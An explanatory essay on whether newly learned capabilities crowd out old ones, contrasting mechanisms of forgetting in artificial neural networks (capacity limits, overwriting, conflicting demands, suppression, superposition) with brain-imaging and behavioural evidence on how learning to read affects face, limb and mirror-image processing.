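# Do newly learned capabilities crowd out existing ones in neural networks?

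## What does it mean for one capability to crowd out another?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, such as translating, writing code and declining dangerous requests. A capability is something a network can do reliably when suitably prompted, measured by its performance on a task. Training a network on a new task changes weights that its existing capabilities also depend on. Sometimes an old capability gets worse as a result, and people then say that the new one has crowded it out. Neuroscientists have a similar argument about the human brain. According to the neuronal recycling hypothesis, reading takes over circuits that evolved for a related function.

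The phrase "crowding out" suggests that a network loses existing capabilities because it runs out of room. There are at least three other possible causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against the others.

### How a network learns

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how quickly the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of examples, often many thousands of times.

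A network's units sit in layers, and the activity of a layer on a given input is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Researchers often treat each property that the network picks up, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog", as a direction in that space. In the model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out, a layer's activity is a weighted sum of such directions:

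h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a network stores more features than that, their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. A readout of one feature then also picks up a little of the others. The resulting error is small as long as the overlapping features rarely occur together.

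Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge collection of text (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good answers and trains it to produce them. Preference optimization uses people's judgments of which of two or more answers is better. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and is trained to favor those that earn a high reward. The reward may come from a learned model of human preferences or from a simple check that a sum is right. All of these methods change the model's weights, unlike prompting.

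### Learning together and learning in sequence

A network can learn two skills jointly or sequentially. In joint training, examples of both skills are mixed together. In sequential training, the network finishes training on task A and then sees only task B. *CurLL* (2025), a framework for testing what language models retain, trains the same small 135-million-parameter architecture both ways, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the order from the effect of the training data.

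A little arithmetic explains why the order matters. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two losses, and η for the size of a step. A step on task B alone moves the weights by −ηg_B, and that changes the loss on task A by roughly

−η (g_A · g_B).

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on A goes up, which is called gradient interference. Joint training includes g_A in every step, so if the loss on A rises, later steps tend to lower it again. In sequential training, the loss being minimized no longer includes A, so it doesn't reflect the damage. Large language models go through both kinds of training, since pretraining uses a broad mixture of data and post-training follows with narrower data.

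The order of training affects people and standard neural networks differently. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) reviews an experiment in which volunteers decided whether to plant pictured trees in one of two gardens. Only leaf density mattered in one garden, and only branch density in the other. Volunteers who practiced one garden at a time did better on a later mixed test than those who had switched between gardens from trial to trial. Standard networks instead reach top performance when the gardens alternate, and forget the first garden when trained on one at a time.

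### Four ways to lose a skill

**Capacity competition** occurs when tasks learned together need more units or parameters than the network has, so it learns some badly or not at all. For example, a small translation model trained on many languages may do poorly on the rare ones. A sign of capacity competition is that a bigger network trained on the same data fixes the problem. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) reports that interference between languages was much smaller at 176 million parameters, and that in still larger models the languages began to help one another. Another useful test is to train the small network on the failing task alone. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used tasks that even their small networks could learn in isolation. When the tasks were mixed, the neurons went to the frequent and simple ones,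 leaving too few for the rare, complex ones. Competition caused that failure, since the networks could learn each task by itself. How much capacity a mixture needs also depends on how much its tasks have in common. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) gives a formal account in which related tasks can reuse the same capacity, while weakly related ones have to compete for it.

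**Overwriting** means that training on a new task changes weights that an old task depended on. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on cars and trucks. Flesch and colleagues point out that weights that solve the new task are not guaranteed to solve the old one, even if other values of the same weights would solve both. Severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first demonstrated in small networks around 1990. The test for overwriting is replay, which means mixing some cats and dogs back into the training on cars and trucks. If the network then keeps both skills without being enlarged, it already had enough room for both.

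**Conflicting demands** arise when two tasks call for different responses to the same or similar inputs. In the two-gardens example, suppose both gardens come up equally often and nothing in the input shows which garden a tree is for. For a tree that belongs in only one of them, the best any network can do is give "plant" and "don't plant" a probability of one half each. Its loss on that tree is then ln 2, about 0.69, however many weights it has. Replay does not help either, since it only replaces forgetting with a permanent compromise. A cue that makes the two cases different inputs does help. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) found that leaving text models trained on several tasks to infer the task from the input did a lot of harm, and that a simple token naming the task was often enough to prevent it.

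Facts can conflict too. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) taught older language models (GPT-2 and GPT-J) 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. When the later facts were simply new, most of the earlier knowledge survived. When they contradicted what the model had learned, the damage spread to unrelated facts. The researchers contrast this with how people responded to the news that Pluto was no longer a planet. Most of us remember both classifications and roughly when the change came. Conflict triggered the damage in these models, but the loss of unrelated facts looks more like overwriting.

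**Suppression** means that an ability is still stored in the network but no longer appears under ordinary prompting. A different prompt or a short bout of retraining may bring it back. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a clean retraining test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this at the end of the training on new people, the model got about 96% of the test questions right, under a stricter scoring rule than the one behind the earlier figures. The retraining had not contained those answers,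 so they must have survived in the weights.

The experiment is convincing because it retrains the network on some questions and tests it on others. If the network relearned the test questions themselves, its recovery would be little evidence of what it had kept.

Real cases are rarely pure suppression or pure overwriting, and some tests cannot tell the two apart. Replay, for instance, prevents both, so its success does not show which one was happening. Both can also occur in one training run. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on new facts only and watched its recall of an older set collapse, partly recover, and then decline slowly and permanently. No old fact had reappeared in training, so the recovery must have drawn on knowledge that the collapse had hidden. The slow decline afterwards was actual erosion of that knowledge. A single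 accuracy measurement at the bottom of the collapse could not have shown whether the knowledge was hidden or lost.

### A changed representation is not a lost skill

Checking whether the network's internal activity on the old task has changed can give both false positives and false negatives for crowding out.

Activity can change completely while behavior stays the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work this out for a network with two layers and no other complications, whose output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Take any invertible matrix Q, multiply the first layer by it, and undo it in the second:

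(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

The output is identical, but the hidden activity has changed from W₁x to QW₁x, which may look nothing like it. Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the hidden activity traced the outline of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. Neuroscientists have recorded something similar in the brains of rodents, monkeys, songbirds and humans. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines representational drift as a change in how a network represents a task without a change in how well it performs the task. So if a brain scan shows that visual cortex responds differently after someone learns to read, that alone is not evidence that the person sees anything worse.

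A network's performance on a task can also collapse while information useful for that task remains in its internal activity. Researchers usually detect this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity while the network itself is held fixed. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained a small image network on ten tasks in a row. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the output layer had stopped choosing the old classes. A probe on the last block of layers still reached 46.8% accuracy on the first task, compared with 61.6% before the later tasks.

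They conclude that the knowledge was mostly intact but inaccessible, which the probe does not quite show. A probe on the network's earliest layers scored about 67%, higher than the network itself ever had on this task, so the probe was evidently learning much of the task itself from general-purpose visual features. Hess (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, raises the related objection that forgetting inside a network can look small in absolute terms, but relative to what the network had gained from learning the task, it tends to be as catastrophic as forgetting at the output.

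### New learning can also help

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another, and it can be good or bad. Backward transfer is an improvement on an old task caused by training on a new one. The usual score, given in *Beyond Static Models* (2026), is the average change in accuracy on the old tasks, measured for each task from just after the network learned it to the end of all training. A negative score means forgetting. Suppose a network learns three tasks, and by the end accuracy on the first has dropped from 90% to 70% while accuracy on the second has risen from 80% to 84%. The score is (−20 + 4) / 2 = −8, which doesn't show that performance on the second task improved.

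Reusing earlier learning can make a new task easier to learn but also interfere with the old one. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught people and small networks where six plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between the two positions. They then taught them six new plants and retested them on the old ones. When the new angle differed from the old one by only 30 degrees, the networks learned it quickly by reusing what they had learned, but then applied it to the old plants as well. When it differed by 180 degrees, they learned slowly and kept the old rule. People showed the same tendency more weakly, and some avoided the interference but learned more slowly. Holton and colleagues compare this to learning Italian after French, which is easier than learning it after Korean but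 lets Italian words slip into one's French.

Whether learning an opposite task causes forgetting depends on the inputs. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), a second task that reversed the outputs of the first caused the most forgetting. Those networks had to give reversed answers to the same inputs as before, whereas Holton's learners encountered the opposite rule with new plants, which a network can encode separately. Calling two tasks "similar" therefore predicts little about forgetting unless one says in what respect they are similar.

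The right response to a lost capability depends on why it was lost. If safety training weakens a model's other skills by overwriting them, replay should recover much of the loss, but if safety and usefulness require different answers to the same request, someone has to choose between them. Unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, has failed if it only suppresses that knowledge and someone else can restore it in a few hours. A developer choosing training data also needs to know whether adding a subject will leave less capacity for the others or make them easier to learn.

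## Does learning to read weaken other kinds of vision?

Reading is a good test of whether a new skill crowds out old ones, because people invented writing only about 5,000 years ago. Ventura (2014) argues in *Let's face it* that this left too little time for a brain system devoted to written words to evolve. Yet people who learn to read develop a visual word form area (VWFA), a small region of the left visual cortex that responds strongly to written words. *The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) notes that this region appears in the same place whatever the script. Adults who never learned to read do not have it.

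The word area probably develops in that patch of cortex because the patch receives input from the center of the gaze, where vision is sharpest, and connects directly to the areas that handle spoken language. The connections seem to matter a great deal. Most people process language mainly in the left hemisphere, but those who process it mainly in the right tend to have their word area on the right too, according to *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (Blauch, Plaut and colleagues, 2025).

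In 2007 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed the neuronal recycling hypothesis to explain how reading, a recent invention, could have such a consistent location in the brain. According to the hypothesis, reading takes over circuits for recognizing objects or faces.

People draw two predictions from this. In the first, cortex that would otherwise have responded to faces or objects should come to respond to words instead. In the second, readers should be worse at whatever that cortex used to do. As with representational drift, the cortex's responses can change without performance getting worse. Most of the evidence so far is about the first prediction.

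### Which part of visual cortex do words take?

The underside of the temporal lobe contains patches that respond more to one kind of picture than to others. There are patches for faces, places, bodies and, in readers, words. Researchers usually map them with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity and divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. They call a voxel face-selective if it responds more to faces than to the other pictures in the experiment.

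Dehaene and colleagues published the best-known evidence for competition in 2010. They scanned 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. Including people who learned as adults helps separate the effect of reading from that of childhood schooling. At the site of the VWFA, better readers responded more strongly to words and slightly less strongly to faces. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, report that the peak of the face response was the same in readers and non-readers. The groups differed only at the edges of the response, in voxels 8 or 12 millimeters from the peak.

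Comparing groups can also mislead because the patches sit in slightly different places in different brains, so averaging many brains can make two neighboring regions look as if they overlap. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues therefore followed individual children. They scanned ten six-year-olds in France six times, from the summer before school to the end of the first school year, and eight came back for a seventh scan a year later. The children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies while watching for the cartoon character Waldo. None could read more than seven words a minute at the first scan, but they averaged 33 by the end of the first school year.

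The word area appeared within two to four months of starting school. The researchers identified the voxels that preferred words in the last scans and checked what they had responded to earlier. Those voxels had responded most to tools, though only modestly, and hardly at all to faces. As the children learned to read, the voxels' response to words grew and their response to tools stayed the same. None of the areas for other categories shrank or moved, and cortex that already had a strong preference before school kept it.

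If that is right, the response to words did not displace the response to faces or erase the weak preference for tools. With only ten children, though, a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues describe the sharing of voxels between words and tools as superposition, but they don't specify what it consists of. Each voxel in their scans was three millimeters wide, large enough to contain separate clusters of neurons, one responding to tools and the other to words. Alternatively, the same neurons could encode both categories along different directions. Only the second would be superposition as researchers use the term for artificial networks, and Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues could not distinguish the two from their scans.

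They also revised the recycling hypothesis. In their new version, responses to words develop in cortex that is still uncommitted when a child starts school, and this blocks neighboring regions from growing into it. The face region keeps expanding for much of childhood, so in someone who never learns to read, it can spread into the space that a reader uses for words. That would explain why the site showed almost no face response in six-year-olds yet responds more to faces in illiterate adults than in literate ones. This account resembles capacity competition, since one skill has less room to develop because another developed first, but nothing is overwritten. The study could not test this account because it covered less than two years of an expansion that takes many.

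Three years later, a Stanford team led by Marisa Nordt found a region that did shrink. They repeatedly scanned 29 children between the ages of 5 and 17, each over one to five years, using pictures that included limbs as a separate category. As word-selective cortex doubled in volume, limb-selective cortex in the same region halved, according to Stanford University (2021). The two changes occurred together within individual children. Nordt said the loss surprised the team because it challenged the theory that new regions form in previously uncommitted cortex. Face-selective regions, which were likely to shrink under the original hypothesis, grew over the same period.

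This doesn't necessarily contradict the French study, which showed children whole bodies without heads but never limbs as a separate category. In the Stanford data, the response to whole bodies did not shrink either. The difference in time span probably matters less, because a new study by Dalski and colleagues that followed children from before school to the end of their first year of school also found limb selectivity falling as word selectivity rose (described in Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues, 2026, *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood*).

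A voxel is limb-selective if it responds more to limbs than to everything else, so it can lose that status because its response to words has grown, even if its response to limbs hasn't fallen. When the Stanford team removed words, faces and limbs from the comparison pictures, none of the changes in volume remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This check used fewer pictures, so it doesn't show that the shrinkage was an artifact, but it does suggest some caution about the word "halved". The French team avoided this problem when they compared the response to tools with the response to a blank screen, and that was the measure that stayed flat.

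Cohnen and colleagues compared 21 children aged 10 to 12 with 20 adults and again found fewer limb-selective voxels in the adults, at least in the left hemisphere. A second limb region, on the side of the left temporal lobe, averaged 718 voxels in the children and 357 in the adults.

It is much less certain that reading causes this. In eye-tracking studies of everyday scenes, preschoolers spend more time looking at hands than adults do, and literate adults spend more time looking at text. Cohnen and colleagues suggest that the cortex may simply be adapting to this change in what people look at. They point out that the shrinkage also occurs in places where no word region is expanding. But a change in viewing habits should affect both hemispheres equally, and the decline is stronger on the left, where the word regions are. Dalski and colleagues propose that young children use the left-sided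 connection between vision and language to interpret gestures, and need it less for hands once they can talk and read fluently. None of these studies included children growing up without learning to read, so they can't separate the effect of reading from that of getting older.

Comparing adults of similar age avoids that problem. In *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019) scanned more than 90 adults in northern India, from completely illiterate to highly literate. The areas that responded to faces and houses were no smaller in better readers. Better readers' early visual areas responded more to pictures of all kinds, and their activity patterns for text and faces were more similar to each other than in non-readers. The researchers conclude that reading reuses the brain's system for recognizing objects without destroying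 anything. Their sample was larger than the one in which Dehaene and colleagues had found the slight loss for faces, so I would give their result more weight on that question.

All of these studies compare people who differ in more than their reading. The only way to isolate the effect of reading is to assign reading instruction at random. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) did this with 48 five-year-olds in the summer before kindergarten. Half went to a camp that taught letters, their sounds and how to blend them into short words. The other half went to a camp that had the same teachers and timetable but taught vocabulary, grammar and listening without any text. Each camp gave 30 hours of teaching over two weeks. Before and after the camps, the children looked at faces, cars and made-up words while magnetoencephalography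 (MEG) recorded the magnetic fields produced by their neural activity.

Children in the letter camp learned more letters and could sound out more short made-up words. In the part of visual cortex where the VWFA normally forms, their response to words rose relative to cars, compared with the language group. Relative to faces, the groups did not differ significantly. Most of the gap came from a fall in the language group's response to words, which no theory had predicted. The rise in the letter group was too small to be significant on its own, but it became clear when the researchers added 16 more children who had taken the letter course without random assignment. Responses to faces and cars held steady in that larger sample.

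Yeatman and colleagues also tested for competition by comparing changes across children. If the response to words grows at the expense of the response to faces, the children with the largest gains for words should show the largest drops for faces, a negative correlation. In the letter group, the correlation was positive (r = +0.48). This doesn't necessarily mean that reading helps the brain respond to faces, because a child who was more alert or had a cleaner recording at the second session would show a larger response to everything.

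The trial is good evidence against a rapid trade-off between words and faces, but it doesn't rule out a slow one. After two weeks the children did not yet have a response that was selective for words, so words could have taken over little cortex from other categories. MEG also can't separate the VWFA from the adjacent face regions in the left hemisphere, so it would miss a small shift in the boundary between them.

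### Does reading push faces to the right hemisphere?

The visual cortex responds to words mainly on the left, and to faces on both sides but more strongly on the right. One explanation is that reading causes the imbalance for faces. *Cross-sectional and longitudinal changes in category-selectivity in visual cortex* (2024), a study of children who had had part of their cortex removed, points out that words and faces make similar demands. Both require sharp central vision and the ability to tell apart items that look alike, such as "hair" and "lair" or two similar men. If words need to be processed on the left, close to the language areas, then faces might rely more on the right.

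Some evidence supports this. In the 2010 study, the right hemisphere responded much more strongly to faces in better readers. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues found that in the ten children they studied, the right hemisphere's response to faces rose with reading speed, even after adjusting for age. Blauch and colleagues cite earlier work in which the start of reading instruction predicted a shift of face processing to the right hemisphere, both in behavior and in electrical recordings from the scalp.

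Bruno Rossion and Aliette Lochy reviewed this literature in 2021 and found little support for the idea that learning to read pushes face recognition into the right hemisphere. Their most telling evidence is that infants a few months old already show stronger responses to faces in the right hemisphere, years before they learn to read. They also found no consistent evidence that literacy changes how well people recognize faces or which hemisphere they use. They suggest looking instead at spoken language, which also relies mostly on the left hemisphere and develops much earlier than reading.

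The infant data show that reading can't create the asymmetry, but reading could still enlarge it, which is all the blocking account requires. The dispute therefore depends on whether the two sides of the brain are linked in the way that competition implies.

Blauch and colleagues tested this in 55 right-handed young adults. For each person and each kind of picture they calculated a laterality index from the strength of the selective response in the left hemisphere (L) and the right (R):

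LI = (L − R) / (L + R).

The index is +1 if the response is entirely on the left and −1 if it is entirely on the right. Someone with a response of 300 on the left and 100 on the right scores +0.5. If learning to read words shifts face responses to the right, people whose word responses are furthest to the left should have face responses furthest to the right, and the two indices should be negatively correlated. The standard comparison instead gave a correlation of 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Measuring each response against a blank screen gave a strong positive correlation, which fell to about 0.3 after the researchers removed the part of the response that words and faces shared with other objects.

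The result is more convincing because two of the researchers, David Plaut and Marlene Behrmann, had developed one of the main theories of word-face competition. The team left two people with strongly right-sided word responses out of the main analysis. The theory makes its most distinctive prediction for such people, but adding them back made little difference.

However, everyone in the study could read well. If learning to read had shifted everyone's face response to the right by about the same amount, comparing readers with each other would not reveal it. A correlation across readers can show that how asymmetric a person's response to words is doesn't determine how asymmetric their response to faces is, but it can't show what their brains would have looked like if they had never learned to read.

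Blauch and colleagues did find competition between tools and faces. In a much larger public collection of brain scans, people with more left-sided responses to tools tended to have more right-sided responses to faces, though the correlation was weak. Responses to faces and bodies tended to be on the same side. The asymmetry for faces was also linked to activity outside the visual cortex. It was stronger in people whose language was more strongly on the left, and it tended to occur with right-sided responses to social scenes. These links fit Rossion and Lochy's suggestion better than the idea that words and faces compete for the same patch of cortex.

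Even a confirmed shift of the face response toward the right hemisphere would not in itself be a loss. People may recognize faces just as well when the response weakens slightly on the left and grows on the right, and the only way to find out is to test their recognition.

### Do readers recognize anything less well?

In 2021, Jeroen van Paridon and colleagues tested face and object recognition in 97 adults from the same socioeconomic background who could read well, read a little or not read at all. The readers were better at recognizing both faces and objects, even after the researchers adjusted for general cognitive ability and familiarity with taking tests. If reading harmed the skills whose circuits it borrows, the readers should have been worse at recognizing faces.

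The evidence does not establish that learning to read makes people better at recognizing faces. People who learn to read usually also get more schooling, and adjusting for test-taking experience may not remove all of its effects. The ten French children's memory for faces improved over the two years, but the number of days they had spent at school predicted the improvement, and adding reading speed did not improve the prediction. Something about school, or about being tested repeatedly, may have helped them. Neither study shows the deficit that destructive competition would produce.

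Brain patterns in older children show a similar result. *Longitudinal development of category representations in ventral temporal cortex* (Nordt, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) measured how distinct each category's pattern of activity was in the 29 children from the Stanford study. The measure was the similarity between patterns for different pictures of the same category, minus their similarity to patterns for other categories. Between ages 5 and 17, the patterns for words became more distinct in the left hemisphere. Those for faces became more distinct in both hemispheres, including the left, where words were supposed to be crowding them out. Children with more distinct face patterns in the right hemisphere recognized faces better, and children with more distinct word patterns in the left hemisphere read better.

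Limbs again did worse, with their patterns becoming less distinct with age. The significant decline was in the right hemisphere, where the patterns for words had not changed significantly. This is another reason to doubt that reading explains all of the change in responses to limbs.

Researchers have mostly tested readers on faces, for which the evidence that they lose cortex to reading is weak. The evidence is strongest for limbs, but the effect on performance there is unknown. When the first results came out, the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study shows children recycle brain regions when acquiring new skills* left the question to future work, and five years later Cohnen and colleagues still list it as open. It is hard to test because people use the sight of hands to judge emotions, follow gestures and work out what someone is about to do, and a person could get worse at one of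 these and not the others. Adults might also need less cortex for hands because they have had more practice.

Broad tests of vision haven't shown that learning to read does harm either. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, a 2015 editorial, discusses a large study of children by Santi and colleagues in which learning to read had no apparent effect on general visual skills. The editorial suggests that reading may affect only the visual habits that interfere with it.

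### Telling b from d

A young child's visual system treats mirror images as equivalent, a property known as mirror invariance. Few natural objects become something else when flipped, and a cup is the same cup whether its handle is on the left or the right. But mirror invariance causes problems in reading the Latin alphabet, because b and d are mirror images and different letters, and beginners often confuse them.

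In an experiment published in 2014, Felipe Pegado and colleagues tested whether unlearning the habit of treating mirror images as the same makes some visual tasks harder. They showed adults pairs of images and asked them to decide quickly whether the two were the same, counting mirror images as the same. Illiterate adults handled mirrored pairs as easily as identical ones, but literate adults had more trouble with the mirrored pairs. The effect was strongest for strings of letters, but it also appeared with unfamiliar letter-like shapes and even with pictures of objects. People who had learned to read as adults showed it too.

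Learning to read makes people slightly worse at treating mirror images as the same, which is the clearest case of reading weakening an ability they already had. But readers of the Latin alphabet do better than people who can't read on tasks that require noticing the reversal. Some trade-off was to be expected, because no one can treat two images as the same and as different at the same time.

Learning letters conflicts with the old habit of responding to a shape and its mirror image in the same way, and for letters the new, separate responses replace the old one. This conflict doesn't explain the trouble with pictures, because a cup looks nothing like a letter, and a visual system could in principle ignore left and right for cups while distinguishing them for letters. The effect on pictures is better described as a new rule spreading beyond the cases that needed it. Holton and colleagues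 found something similar when their networks applied a rule learned for new plants to the old ones.

Evidence from other scripts supports the idea that readers start noticing mirror reversals because of the demands of the alphabet, not because of reading itself. Written Tamil doesn't require readers to distinguish mirror-image letters. Eric Pederson reported in 2003 that people in southern India who read only Tamil tended to overlook mirror reversals much as non-readers did, while those who could also read the Latin alphabet noticed them. If the change came from words occupying a patch of cortex, people who read only Tamil should have shown it too, since they also have a word area.

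The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of the recycling hypothesis's claim that reading takes over existing visual cortex. Responses in visual cortex do shift as children learn to read, mostly in areas that previously had no strong preference or responded most to limbs, and reading may limit how far the face region later expands in the left hemisphere. No one has shown that readers are worse at recognizing faces, and readers did better in the best direct test. The only established drawback is a slight difficulty in treating mirror images as the same, which arises because readers must tell mirror-image letters apart, not because they run short of cortex.

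## When does a network lack the capacity for everything in its training data?

Learning to read does not seem to leave people short of visual cortex, but researchers can't test this by varying the size of a person's brain. With artificial networks, they can train several sizes on the same data and see what the small ones fail to learn. Interpreting the results requires some idea of how much a network of a given size can hold, and networks can hold far more than one feature per unit.

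### How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

Suppose a layer has one unit and must represent two features, each present in 1% of inputs. The first feature can set the unit to +1 and the second can set it to −1. The next layer recovers both with ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative. One ReLU receives the unit's value and responds only to the first feature. Another receives the negated value and responds only to the second. This encoding fails when both features are present, because +1 and −1 cancel and the unit's value is 0, just as it is when neither is present. If the features occur independently, this happens in one of every 10,000 inputs. A layer that used its only unit for the first feature would miss the second in one of every 100.

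Shi and colleagues use this example to show that superposition needs rare features and a nonlinear readout. Without the ReLUs, no readout of that single number could explain more than half of the variation in either feature, no matter how rare both features were.

Most of this work builds on a toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which small networks learned to compress features into a narrow layer and reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were usually present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, networks stored more of them in overlapping directions, and could fit all five by pointing them toward the corners of a pentagon.

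Features overlap much less in the wide layers of a language model. The overlap between two features is the dot product of their directions, each of length 1. With the first direction as an axis, the overlap is the other direction's coordinate along it. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so if the direction is random, each square has the same average, 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore 1/√d, or about 0.03 when d is 1,000. Arranging the directions carefully hardly reduces this once features far outnumber dimensions, because the average squared overlap cannot then fall much below 1/d.

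The number of directions that fit under a fixed limit on overlap grows exponentially with the layer's width d, so a wide layer is unlikely to run out of them. Errors arise when many features are active at once. If k other features are active at full strength, their overlaps add up to an error of roughly √(k/d). In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, ten active features produce a negligible error of about 0.1, but 250 produce an error of about 0.5, which is too large to detect reliably whether a feature is present. These estimates are for the average case. For a single linear readout to work for every combination of k active features, according to Shi and colleagues, the width must grow nearly with k², but only with the logarithm of the number of features stored.

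A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored, and computing takes more room than storing. Shi and colleagues report a proof of this by Adler and Shavit for networks that work out whether particular pairs of features are both present. The number of pairs whose answers a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, m. But a design with a fixed number of layers that can be set up to produce any chosen list of answers can handle only about m²/log m pairs. The number of weights in a layer also grows with m², so this is close to a limit on answers per weight. A highly structured list may need fewer weights. Still, a network will usually run short of weights for computing with its features long before it runs short of directions for storing them.

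### Blur everything or drop something

A network short of capacity can store everything a little less accurately, or store some things well and drop others. Only the second looks like crowding out in tests of one skill at a time.

Whether a network drops some tasks or does all of them less accurately can depend on how training penalizes errors. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a separate ReLU to each of 100 inputs. When trained on squared error, the network computed the ReLU for half of the inputs and dropped the rest. The researchers then trained a new network on the error raised to the fourth power, which penalizes one large error much more than many small ones. This network computed the ReLU for all 100 inputs, using five to seven neurons for each, but its outputs were about a fifth too small.

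Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, produced both outcomes in a version of the 2022 toy model. They controlled superposition through weight decay, a steady pull of the weights toward zero. With enough weight decay, their networks represented only the most frequent features, and the loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred. When the researchers reversed the pull, pushing each feature's direction toward full length, the networks represented every feature with some overlap. The loss then fell in proportion to 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies, because it grows with the squared overlap between features, which averages 1/width.

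They then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output layer of such a model has a direction for each token in its vocabulary, so there are often more than 50,000 directions in a few thousand dimensions. Squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91 (± 0.04), so doubling the width removes a little under half of it.

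This is good evidence that large models rely on overlapping directions, but weaker evidence that overlap is what limits them. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in the layers between input and output, which their theory does not cover. They measured overlap only in the output layer and treated each token as one feature.

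If the theory is roughly right, too little width makes a language model slightly less accurate everywhere. But small models also fail outright at some tasks that larger models learn, and the theory doesn't explain those failures.

### Which features a small network drops

Huang and colleagues found that their small networks favored the frequent and simple tasks in a mixture. They also proved a rule for what such a network keeps.

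In their model, the input is a list of random numbers, and each task depends on its own set of directions in that input, some more strongly than others. All the tasks share an encoder, which compresses the input to N numbers. Each task then has its own linear decoder. The utility of a feature is

utility = (how often the task comes up) × (the feature's strength within that task).

The encoder of width N with the lowest total loss keeps the N features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to. This follows because no two tasks share a direction, so keeping a feature lowers the total loss by exactly that feature's utility.

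In this example, two tasks each have features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. One task makes up 95% of the training examples and the other 5%. The common task's first feature has a utility of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The table shows the top of the ranking and how it changes if the rare task's share rises to 15%.

| Rank | Rare task at 5% | Rare task at 15% |
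|---|---|---|
| 1 | common task, 1st feature (0.950) | common task, 1st feature (0.850) |
| 2 | common task, 2nd feature (0.238) | common task, 2nd feature (0.213) |
| 3 | common task, 3rd feature (0.106) | **rare task, 1st feature (0.150)** |
| 4 | common task, 4th feature (0.059) | common task, 3rd feature (0.094) |
| 5 | **rare task, 1st feature (0.050)** | common task, 4th feature (0.053) |

At 5%, an encoder of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task, even though it could easily learn that task's main feature. At 15%, an encoder of width 3 is enough.

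The network captures less of the common task's signal as a result. At width 3, it used to keep that task's first three features, which carry 83% of the signal. After the change it keeps only two, which carry 76%. Meanwhile, the share of the rare task's signal that it captures rises from nothing to 61%. In this model, the rare task gains more than the common task loses, which is a net improvement for anyone who cares about the two equally. The training loss, however, weights each task by how often it comes up.

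More training doesn't help a task that the network lacks the capacity to learn. Huang and colleagues trained networks of several widths on 32 tasks for a million steps, ten times their usual number, and the error on the tasks that did not fit stayed near that of always guessing the average. Frequency alone doesn't decide what a network learns first. When the tasks differed in complexity, networks sometimes learned a strong feature of a rare task ahead of a weak feature of a more common one.

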